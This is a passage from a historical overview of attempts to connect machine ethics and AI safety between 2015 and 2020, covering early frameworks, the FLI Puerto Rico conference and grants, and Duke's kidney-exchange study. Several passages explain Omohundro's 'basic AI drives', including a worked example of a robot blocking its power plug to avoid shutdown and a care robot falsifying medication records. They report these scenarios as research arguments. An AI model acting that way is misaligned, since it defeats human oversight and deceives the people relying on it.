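# Attempts to connect machine ethics and AI safety, 2015 to 2020

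## Machine ethics and AI safety before 2015

Machine ethics is research on computer systems that take ethical considerations into account when they choose actions. AI safety here means research on keeping AI systems, especially future and very capable ones, controllable and beneficial. Researchers in both fields ask how to get a machine to behave well, but until 2015 they were mostly different people with different machines in mind. Machine ethicists thought about trains, hospital software and household robots. Safety researchers thought about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do, and about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Between 2015 and 2020, conferences, grants and workshops brought the two groups together.

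### What machine ethicists set out to build

Machine ethics was also called machine morality, artificial morality and computational morality (Wallach, 2007, *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*). Wendell Wallach, who worked at Yale's bioethics centre, and his closest collaborator, the philosopher Colin Allen, took up the subject because automated systems were already making decisions about people. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) described how a credit card company's computer blocked Allen's card after he drove from Texas to California, because the pattern looked like theft. A phone call fixed the problem, but they asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

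James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, proposed four grades of ethical agent in 2006 and restated them with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, such as a cash machine that hands out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult does.

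Moor told the field to aim for explicit agents because he thought full agents were too ambitious for the time being and implicit ones too modest. He did not think machines' lack of consciousness was a serious obstacle, since a chess program plays good chess without being conscious. He was more worried about their lack of common sense, and he expected the first successes in narrow settings.

Wallach drew a related distinction between operational and functional morality. In operational morality, designers can foresee every situation a machine will meet and program the right response to each. A machine needs functional morality, the ability to assess moral considerations itself, once it has too much freedom of action for its designers to foresee every situation.

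### A patient refuses her medication

The magazine Yale Scientific, in a profile of Wallach, illustrated operational morality with a care robot that brings an elderly patient her pills, which she refuses. The case counts as operational morality because designers can anticipate it. It gets harder if the robot must judge how much this particular refusal matters. In 2005 Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality*, divided the possible methods for building moral machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches.

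A top-down designer gives the robot explicit moral rules or a whole ethical theory. For example, the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and the second requires it to obey humans unless that would conflict with the first. A robot following these laws would treat a patient's refusal as an order, but it would keep pressing the patient because preventing harm takes priority. Moor pointed out that the first law, read literally, might oblige a household robot to leave home and prevent harm elsewhere.

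A utilitarian robot would instead score each option by multiplying the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure (from +2 to −2) by its duration in days and its probability, then adding up the results. It picks the option with the highest total. In an invented example, skipping a heart drug brings a 10% chance of ten days' serious illness, so accepting the patient's refusal scores 0.1 × 10 × −2 = −2. Calling a nurse annoys the patient for half a day, which scores 0.5 × −1 = −0.5, so the robot calls the nurse. If the pill is a mild painkiller, and skipping it brings a 10% chance of one uncomfortable day, accepting the refusal scores −0.1, so the robot accepts it. It seems right that the answer changes with the stakes, but the sum gives no weight to the patient's right to refuse the pill. The robot would also have to stop counting consequences somewhere. Allen and colleagues noted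 that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, so some ethical principles cannot be effectively computed.

A bottom-up designer rewards the robot for acceptable behaviour instead of writing down an ethical theory. The robot practises in simulation or trains on records of how good nurses handled patients who refused medication. It might learn to treat a confused patient at three in the morning differently from a lucid one who is tired of the side effects, without being given a rule for it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its observed behaviour, is a related approach. Wallach had reservations because learning and evolution are slow and it is unclear what goal the designer should set for them. The patient's family also cannot get a reason from a trained network that they could argue with.

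A hybrid combines the two, and a working prototype existed. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a reminder system called EthEl for this dilemma. They started from the medical duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy, and scored each possible action from +2 to −2 on each duty. The duties often conflict and there is no agreed formula for ranking them, so the Andersons had a learning program derive one from cases. Only 18 cases were possible for their type of dilemma. The program trained on four of them and arrived at this principle: challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. The principle gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases.

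A doctor tells EthEl when a dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good the patient would lose, and how many hours the harm and the loss would each take. As time passes, the scores change, so that the principle comes to favour a reminder and later, if the patient ignores it, a message to the doctor.

The Andersons' result was real, but it covered only three duties and two possible actions. The "accepted answers" came from one textbook discussion, and the Andersons assumed that bioethicists agreed with it. Building hybrids for open-ended situations was harder. Allen (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, described human moral agency as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up processes, and thought that engineers were a long way from building anything as sophisticated.

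### What AI safety researchers feared

Safety researchers started instead with a machine that is extremely good at reaching a badly specified goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies "drives", which *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) defines as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

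The argument needs no malice and no emotion. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, took it in steps:

- An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. How it works inside makes no difference.
- If it can alter its own software, better algorithms will help it from then on, so self-improvement serves almost any goal.
- An alteration that changed the goal would be a disaster by the standard of the present goal, so the system will protect the goal it has.
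- A system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. One that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A self-improving system will remove such faults, and in the limit it will behave as if it maximised expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability.
- A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, and more energy and matter help with nearly everything. So self-protection and the acquisition of resources follow as well.

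Invented numbers can also illustrate the self-protection step. A robot expects to win 500 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner unplugs it. It estimates a one-half chance of being unplugged, so its expected total is 250 games. If blocking access to the plug would cut that chance to one in ten, the total would rise to 450. Blocking the plug is the better move because the robot's goal includes no penalty for it.

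Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that this claim made listeners at his lectures stand up red in the face. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University, makes a more technical objection. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so no amount of computing power would let it use strategies in the outside world. That is correct for a chess engine, which has no move that would stop someone from unplugging it. The objection is much weaker against the systems Omohundro's claim was about, which model the wider world, including themselves. People still disagree about whether anyone will build such systems and give them open-ended goals.

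Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate ones, as Omohundro's robot does. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a much wider public. It divided the possible remedies into limiting what a system can do and shaping what it aims at. The second approach, making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values, came to be called value alignment.

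The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, had worked mainly on this well before the book. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Its staff worked on mathematical questions, such as how an agent could rewrite itself and still keep its goals. It also ran public events, including the Singularity Summit. The August 2008 notice in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the 'robotics/AI' category* (2008) announced the third summit and named Bostrom among past speakers.

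The care robot shows how far apart the two outlooks were. If it were far more capable than EthEl and its target were the number of doses recorded as taken, falsifying the record would be easier than persuading the patient. Omohundro described the same fault in a chess robot that adds to its own counter of wins instead of playing. A nurse who meant to switch the care robot off would be an obstacle to its target. A machine ethicist would reply that the robot needs better duties. But the duties are also a specification, which somebody wrote down or trained on a handful of cases, and the safety researcher worries about what a very capable system does where they are slightly wrong.

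### Contacts before 2015

The two groups knew of each other, and some machine ethicists had considered the safety researchers' scenario and dismissed it. In 2006, Allen and colleagues wrote, "Neither will advanced robots enslave or exterminate us," and called it a safe bet that the events of the *Terminator* films would not happen by 2029. They were trying to get engineers to take a young field seriously, and talk of killer machines made that harder.

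*Yale Scientific* gave "friendly AI" as another name for machine ethics, although Yudkowsky used the term for his own project.

The first conference on AGI, held at the University of Memphis in March 2008, brought together people from machine ethics and AI safety. Ron Arkin, a roboticist who designed ethical controls for armed robots, spoke at its workshop on ethical and social implications and closed by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro, speaking later at the workshop, replied that, unfortunately, even chess robots could do harm. The conference proceedings include Omohundro's paper and one by Arkin on embedding ethics in a robot's architecture, according to the contents in VLDB's *AGI 2008* (2008). A year later, the workshop programme in AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* listed a talk called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us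 All" by Selmer Bringsjord, a machine ethicist who wanted formal proofs that a robot would take only permissible actions. It also listed a panel on whether AI might suddenly leap past human ability.

In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society of mainstream AI researchers, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures at Asilomar in California, co-chaired by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Wallach and Allen (2009) posted the membership on their blog in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The 25 names do not include Wallach, Allen, Moor or the Andersons, who had spent years on moral decision-making in machines, or the safety researchers Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The panel's interim report, later quoted in Wallach's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and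 Robotics*, recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", the runaway cycle of machines improving themselves that safety researchers feared most. The AI profession's mood had changed by the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015.

### What would count as a lasting connection

People can share a platform and go home unchanged, so attendance lists are weak evidence. Four outcomes are better signs that a meeting connected the two fields:

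- **Joint papers**, with authors from both sides working on one problem. Separate papers in one volume, like Arkin's and Omohundro's, do not count.
- **Shared funding**, meaning a grant that paid people from both fields to work on the same project. Before 2015 the money was separate: the US National Science Foundation supported the Andersons, and MIRI relied on private donors.
- **Shared institutions**, such as a centre, a journal or a regular conference that outlived the meeting and that both groups used.
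- **People trained in both fields**, above all students who learned the methods of each and went on to use them.

This standard is reasonable, because machine ethicists had already met much of it in work between philosophy and computer science. Within a few years, a philosopher and a computer scientist wrote papers together, held a federal grant, organised an AAAI symposium in 2005 and edited a special issue of a journal in 2006.

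## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the research grants that followed

At the start of 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit that had begun work the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended, the talks lasted three days, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for the event. Within six months the conference had led to an open letter, a document on research priorities and a grant round worth about $7 million. Machine ethicists and AI safety researchers, who until then had been funded by different sources, could both apply for the grants.

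### Who went to Puerto Rico

The conference was mainly about the safety of AGI. Wallach, who attended, recalled that the organisers were also interested in possible job losses from automation, and that the programme included a talk on the United Nations meetings in Geneva about a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Most guests were leading AI researchers, but FLI also invited a few social scientists, legal theorists and philosophers. The AI researchers saw the gathering as one of the first to include people from other fields.

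Wallach was struck by how few participants worked in machine ethics, engineering ethics or resilience engineering, which studies how people keep complex systems running when something goes wrong. He also noted the absence of researchers on "normal accidents", the failures that arise from the way the parts of a complicated system interact. He guessed that the organisers either knew little about this work or did not think it a high priority. He granted that these fields deal more with nearer-term safety than with controlling AGI.

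Wallach gave no numbers, and he had a stake in the point. He later won an FLI grant to bring these fields together, and he made the point in his report on that project. But the agenda supports him, because specialists in care robots or industrial accidents are not the obvious people to invite to a conference mainly about a machine that nobody has built yet. He also noted that algorithmic bias and algorithmic transparency got little or no attention in Puerto Rico, though both became central to machine learning safety over the next two years.

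### The open letter and Elon Musk's $10 million

FLI published its open letter in January 2015. The signatories argued that AI research had progressed far enough for researchers to start asking how to make AI "robust and beneficial", and that useful work on this could begin immediately. Heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed, as did the founders of DeepMind, and the letter had more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year.

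Signing took little effort, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what the signatories went on to do, but the signatures did bring in money. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Wallach remembered Musk making the commitment during the meeting, and the public announcement came afterwards.

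### Where the call for proposals put machine ethics

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued its call for proposals the same month and attached the research priorities document as a source of examples. In its application, MIRI cited the document as calling for research on beneficial behaviour in systems that learn as broadly as humans and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. FLI's call for proposals, which is on the page for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, covered a much wider range of research topics, grouped under computer science, law and ethics, economics, and education and outreach. It also asked separately for a research centre on AI policy.

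FLI placed machine ethics under law and ethics, alongside legal liability, autonomous weapons and privacy. It asked, for example, how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost, and whether national standards should govern such trade-offs. Suppose a truck is 99% certain to suffer $20,000 of damage if it stays in its lane. Swerving would avoid the damage but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a cyclist. A truck that minimises expected cost will swerve if its software values the injury at less than 0.99 × 20,000 ÷ 0.001, or $19.8 million. Standards are relevant because someone has to choose that value, and it is not obvious that it should be the manufacturer.

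FLI listed four problems under computer science. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets them does not behave in unwanted ways. Security means keeping out people who would manipulate the system, and control means letting humans keep meaningful control of it once it is running. Value alignment is not named among the topics. The closest is validity, which FLI glossed as "Did I build the right system?"

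FLI therefore classified the safety researchers' central problem as engineering, and machine ethics as a set of questions for lawyers and regulators. Machine ethicists would not have divided the problems that way. The Andersons had built working software that applied a moral principle, and their question was as technical as any on the computer science list.

FLI also gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if it came to greatly exceed current capabilities. Applicants could work on advanced AI directly, or on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists, repeated this condition when it announced the call. The condition gave applicants with near-term projects a reason to mention advanced AI, and some did. Adrian Weller of Cambridge proposed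 a one-year study of simple agents that police one another, but opened his summary by asking which moral system would suit "potentially super-intelligent machines". Michael Wooldridge's team at Oxford, which wanted to draft a code of ethics for AI researchers, said it would also look at whether such codes could reduce the risks of future research on superintelligence.

### How the reviewers chose

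Applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March 2015, or up to 1,000 words if they wanted to set up a centre. FLI's reviewers invited the best applicants to send a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts assessed the proposals, a panel ranked them in late June, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July. The criteria included scientific merit, the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, and impact per dollar.

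Almost 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. FLI's 16 reviewers picked 37 teams, about one applicant in eight. FLI gave the total awarded as about $7 million in *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015), $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million on its programme page. The amounts on the published list of awards add up to $6,704,830, and the percentages below use that sum.

Musk's money covered $6 million of this round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had just named risks from AI as one of its priorities, gave the other $1,186,000. Its staff had seen the first-round applications and decided that FLI would otherwise have to reject good ones. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, joined the review panel. He argued for moving 11 proposals to the second round, of which ten advanced and four received grants.

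The funding process affected who won grants. Musk's donation had to go out in equal parts over three years, which made one- and two-year projects hard to fit in, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped applicants spread their budgets. Finalists also heard that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The call for proposals had listed about $100,000 to $500,000 as the usual size of a project grant, but ten of the 32 were for less than $100,000. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure to request less money might have led some strong teams to withdraw and might partly explain why there was so little work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

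### Where the money went

The table sorts all 37 awards by what each applicant proposed to produce, based on the Future of Life Institute's published project summaries. The applicant's field and the word "ethics" in a title do not affect the sorting. An award counts as machine ethics if the team wanted a system to use or learn moral rules, norms or concepts. It counts as preference learning if the system would work out what people want from their choices, judgements or instructions. Technical reliability covers work to make systems provably correct, robust, secure, explainable or stable, whatever their goals. Policy and forecasting covers laws, codes, economic analysis and predictions. Community building covers events and training.

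| Category | Awards | Total | Share | Lead applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 4 | $695,000 | 10.4% | Conitzer, Rossi, Sotala, Weld |
| Preference learning | 4 | $719,689 | 10.7% | Christiano, Evans, Ouyang, Russell |
| Technical reliability | 15 | $2,392,194 | 35.7% | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Fallenstein, Herd, Kumar, Li, Liang, Parkes, Platzer, Rubinstein, Steunebrink, Veloso, Weller, Ziebart |
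| Policy and forecasting | 10 | $2,449,140 | 36.5% | Asaro, Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Roff, Selman, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge |
| Community building | 4 | $448,807 | 6.7% | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach |

A few of these grants could be classified differently. Weller's summary uses a lot of ethical language, but he proposed to study agents that watch other agents and report odd behaviour, which is closer to monitoring. Wooldridge's code was for human researchers, not machines. If both counted as machine ethics, that category would rise to $870,000, or 13%. David Parkes of Harvard wanted to design rules under which many AI systems would behave well together, which could be called economics. None of these changes would alter the general picture, in which machine ethics and preference learning each got about a tenth of the money.

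The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre that would develop policies for governments and companies to adopt before AI exceeded human abilities in most domains. This was more than twice the combined total for the four machine ethics projects. The other nine awards in the policy and forecasting group totalled $949,140. Bostrom's summary does not mention machine ethics, which suggests that the centre did not connect the two fields.

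FLI had expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. Computer science got 46%, and education and events got 7%. Policy, law, ethics and economics together got 47%, against an expected 35%, mostly because of the Oxford-Cambridge centre. These figures count machine ethics under law and ethics, as the call did.

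Wallach is the only person on FLI's list of grant recipients who had helped build machine ethics before 2015, and his grant was for workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Allen, Moor, the Andersons, Arkin and Bringsjord are not on the list. FLI listed only lead applicants, so one of them may have worked on somebody else's project, and it kept rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them applied. Either way, the main research grants in machine ethics went to computer scientists who were better known for other work. The safety researchers did better, since Bostrom and MIRI both won grants in their own names.

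### The awards on ethics and human preferences

Two of the machine ethics projects were large enough to produce their own lines of research. Vincent Conitzer's project at Duke University was on building moral judgement into AI, and Francesca Rossi's at the University of Padova was on ethical principles for groups of humans and machines that make decisions together.

Daniel Weld of the University of Washington received $200,000 for "Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning". A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal, but it has no information about which side effects are bad. If a robot's quickest route to the kitchen goes through a child's tower of blocks, the planner takes only the length of the route into account. Weld wanted to give such programs a set of social norms that they would never knowingly violate. He named two difficulties with this top-down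 approach. The planner needs algorithms that respect the norms while still achieving its goals, and the words in the norms need "grounding", meaning the program must be able to connect a word like "harm" to things it can detect.

Kaj Sotala, at the small non-profit Theiss Research, took a bottom-up approach with a grant of only $20,000. He proposed to review the literature on how people acquire concepts and to test whether deep learning could acquire moral concepts in a similar way. He reasoned that a system cannot respect human values if it does not share the concepts humans use to express them.

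Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, won the largest project grant, $342,727 for "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning". He wanted AI systems to learn what people want by observing them, as people do with one another. But behaviour is a poor guide to what people want when they lack the ability to get it. Russell's summary gives the example that our failure to cure cancer so far is no evidence that we don't care about it. Machines also have limited time to reason, so a self-driving car cannot spend a minute working out its passenger's preferences before it brakes. Russell planned to address both problems with metareasoning, which means reasoning about how much reasoning to do.

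Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how to infer people's preferences when they make mistakes. Existing algorithms assumed that people choose the best action available to them, but people procrastinate, give in to impulses, and plan worse routes than Google Maps.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine sees a man put off his tax return and has to judge whether he cares about filing on time. It starts at even odds. If it assumes that people nearly always act on their preferences, it may put the chance of delay at 5% for a man who cares and 95% for a man who doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%, that he cares. If the machine accounts for procrastination and puts the first chance at 60%, the probability becomes 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.95), or about 39%. The same behaviour leads to a different answer because the machine uses a different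 theory of human error.

This is also the method's weak point, because a machine with the wrong theory of error will confidently learn the wrong values. Evans planned to check the algorithms' conclusions against people's own judgements of their preferences. This would catch some of these mistakes, but it relies on people knowing what they prefer. He also meant to ask whether a machine could learn all of human values this way.

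The other two preference-learning awards were smaller. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, got $50,000 to study systems that act as a human operator would have if consulted. This could be nearly as safe as real human control and much cheaper, provided the system predicts the operator correctly. Long Ouyang, also at Theiss Research, got $99,750 to make software that writes programs from a user's examples and interprets the request sensibly. Existing software of this kind might just return "a" when asked for a word that starts with the letter a.

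None of these four summaries contains a moral theory or a list of duties, which is the main difference from machine ethics as the Andersons practised it. The care robot's designers asked which considerations count when a patient refuses a pill, whereas Russell and Evans would have had the robot learn what the patient wants. The two questions overlap, but a patient can want something that the robot should challenge under the Andersons' principle.

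Three more awards approached ethics through law and policy. Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received $116,974 to work on liability. If a robot injures someone by behaving in a way its makers could not have predicted, it is hard to say who should pay, because the robot is not a legal person and its makers may not have been careless. Asaro proposed to distinguish causal, legal and moral agency and to write a book-length study with recommendations for regulators.

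Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Governments had adopted the phrase in the UN talks without agreeing what it meant. She planned to bring together computer scientists, roboticists, ethicists, lawyers and diplomats to define it, and to publish a database of weapons that were already partly autonomous. Article 36, an organisation that worked with diplomats, would share the results with them. Roff insisted in her summary that this was not a problem for the distant future. FLI funded her even though it gave priority to work that would matter for far more capable AI.

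Wooldridge's $125,000 paid for three Oxford researchers with backgrounds in AI, philosophy and applied ethics. They wanted to apply lessons from medicine, where codes of ethics are part of ordinary research, to medical AI, autonomous vehicles and automated trading. On paper, this was one of the few awards that employed philosophers and computer scientists together. Wallach's grant also combined the two fields, because he applied with Russell and with Bart Selman, an AI researcher at Cornell, but it was for meetings. Most of the other teams worked within one field, so FLI funded both groups without giving many of their members a shared project.

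### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy (2017) published an assessment in April 2017, about a year and a half into the projects. By then FLI had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. That is a little over one paper per project, which is respectable given the short time and small budgets. Many of the three-year projects had around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

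Workshops are weaker evidence because participation requires only attendance. Still, FLI's record of its grantees' activities shows some exchange between the fields. Rossi gave a talk on moral preferences in MIRI's 2016 colloquium series, and Thomas Dietterich, who had a grant for making AI cautious in unfamiliar situations, spoke at the Hastings Center that April.

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to help the field of AI safety grow. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, thought four of the projects particularly likely to do that. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It would probably not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy, a description that fits Asaro's and Roff's. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, who would probably have done similar work without the money.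 Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

He was not a detached judge either, since he had helped FLI run the competition, his employer had paid for part of it, and FLI staff read the review before it came out. His criticisms are therefore more believable than his praise. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety while the researchers carried on with what they would have done anyway. Grants on new subjects have long had this problem, and the call had invited it by accepting near-term work as a first step towards long-term safety. A computer scientist already working on verification or anomaly detection needed only to describe the work a little differently. The same could have happened with machine ethics, and a project that was only relabelled would have been no more connected to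 AI safety than it was in 2014.

The review doesn't show whether it did. It omits most project names to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, and it names none of the four machine ethics projects. The awards to Conitzer, Rossi, Weld and Sotala could be among the four that impressed Dewey or among those that worried him. Even a high rating would have measured a project's contribution to AI safety, which a machine ethics team could make without working with a safety researcher.

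## The Duke project on moral judgement and kidney allocation

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded Vincent Conitzer $200,000 for a project called *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Conitzer, a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke University, worked with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and with Jana Schaich Borg of Duke's Social Science Research Institute. The team was much like the ones that had started machine ethics. In their project summary, they noted that some AI systems choose actions by their consequences, but that people also consider rights (such as privacy), roles (such as those within a family), past actions (such as promises) and motives. They wanted to build a system that weighs all of these and makes plausible moral judgements in realistic situations.

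The summary includes the hope that the work will help "future highly-advanced AI systems" act ethically, which suited FLI's priorities. Conitzer was not very worried about such systems. In *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, Kumar (2016) reports him as saying that a rogue AI wiping out humanity was not a viable threat and would not be one for a long time, so his team was not trying to prevent it. But he thought it sensible to start discussing rules for human-like AI, because it might be only decades away. The project used AI safety funding to study a question from machine ethics.

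### Two ways to give a machine moral judgement

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) looked for a general method so that engineers would not need new ad hoc rules for every application. They proposed two methods and compared them to Wallach and Allen's distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches.

One of the Duke group's approaches was to extend game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each person's result depends on what others do. They illustrated it with the trust game, in which player 1 has $100 and can give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and passes it to player 2, who can return as much as he likes. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 receives $150, and if he returns $75, she ends up with $125. If both players care only about their own money, player 2 will return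 nothing, and player 1, foreseeing this, will give up nothing. In experiments, though, people generally give money in both roles.

Conitzer and his co-authors thought that player 2 owes player 1 money because of what she did, and that simply making him care about her income would miss this. If he had won the same $150 in a lottery, he could keep it without betraying her. The program therefore has to take past actions into account while it solves the game. Conitzer had already worked on a method for this, which solves the game for selfish players, adjusts their preferences in light of the solution, and solves it again. In the selfish solution, player 1 keeps her $100. In the next round, player 2 wants her to get at least that much, as long as he does no worse than before. If she gives up $50, he will now return at least $50, which still leaves him with up to $100.

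This method only covered games with two players who can see everything that has happened. A deeper problem was that a game tree leaves out some things that matter morally. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless player 1 diverts it, in which case it will kill someone else. The two branches of the tree look identical, but many people think it is worse to divert the train than to leave it alone. Conitzer and his co-authors suggested labelling one option at each decision as the passive one. They also noted that a game does not represent what people deserve for things they did before it began.

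The other method was machine learning. Researchers describe many dilemmas as lists of features, such as how many people are likely to die and who was at fault, and ask people to judge them. A program then learns which features lead people to call an action wrong. In an early test, the team's best program correctly predicted people's moral ratings on a five-point scale 55% of the time. Kumar compares this with 20% for random guessing, but always guessing the most common rating would also beat 20% unless all five were equally common.

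Some critics had suggested that a machine trained on human judgements could at best be as moral as humans. Conitzer and his co-authors replied that combining many people's views could cancel out individual mistakes, and that a program might discover general principles that people had missed. The first reply works only for mistakes that people make independently. Conitzer himself gave a counterexample when he said that the same surveys would have produced much more racist and sexist answers a hundred years earlier. Averaging would not have removed a prejudice that most respondents shared.

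### How a kidney exchange finds matches

The project's best-known study tested the machine-learning approach on a real problem. Rachel Freedman, then a Duke undergraduate, worked on it for her thesis, and the team ran its surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. Freedman and colleagues presented a first version at the AAAI conference in 2018. The details here come from the journal version, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020).

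Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate, but whose kidney their body would reject. A kidney exchange matches these pairs of patients and donors with each other. In the simplest case, the donor in each of two pairs gives a kidney to the patient in the other. In a loop of three pairs, the first donor gives to the second patient, the second donor to the third patient, and the third donor to the first patient. Surgeons carry out all the transplants in a loop at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Exchanges therefore usually limit loops to between two and four pairs.

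The software looks for the set of loops that gives the most patients a kidney without using any pair twice. This is hard to compute for a large pool, and exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands do it with algorithms from AI research. Most exchanges also give some transplants more weight than others. The researchers complained that committees often set these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way.

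Sometimes two solutions save the same number of patients. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Either way, two patients get kidneys and one is left waiting. Without further instructions, the software's choice depends on details of its design that have nothing to do with the patients.

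### What the survey respondents were asked

The team first had to decide which facts about a patient could count. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to list four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was listed 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. For health problems linked to behaviour, such as drinking, the figures were 53 and 5, and for other health problems they were 44 and 9. The team kept these three because the next most popular attribute, whether the patient had dependents, got only 18 mentions in favour. Age had an advantage because the instructions used it as an example.

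The team then made up eight patients by combining two values of each attribute. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people each saw all 28 possible pairs of these patients and chose who should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices. Respondents earned $1 and took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice including reading the instructions.

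Participants chose the young, healthy patient who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in 6.4%. Drinking affected their choices more than cancer did, since they preferred a patient with cancer who rarely drank to an otherwise healthy heavy drinker of the same age.

The attributes fell well short of the aims in the grant summary. They leave out rights, roles and motives, and drinking is the only past action they cover. An attribute for dependents would have covered family roles, but too few people mentioned dependents for it to be included.

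### Turning choices into weights

To turn the choices into weights, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each patient *i* a weight *w*, and the probability that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

The researchers illustrated this with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 people judging each pair. In the example, 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a's weight can be set at 1. The best fit then gives b a weight of 0.57 and c a weight of 0.40. The model predicts that 1 ÷ (1 + 0.57), or about 64%, will choose a over b, close to the 63% in the example. It also predicts 71% for a over c and 59% for b over c. The fit is not exact because the model has only two free weights to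 account for three results.

In the real survey, the young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a weight of 1. The same patient with cancer in remission got 0.236, the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank got 0.070, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer got 0.003.

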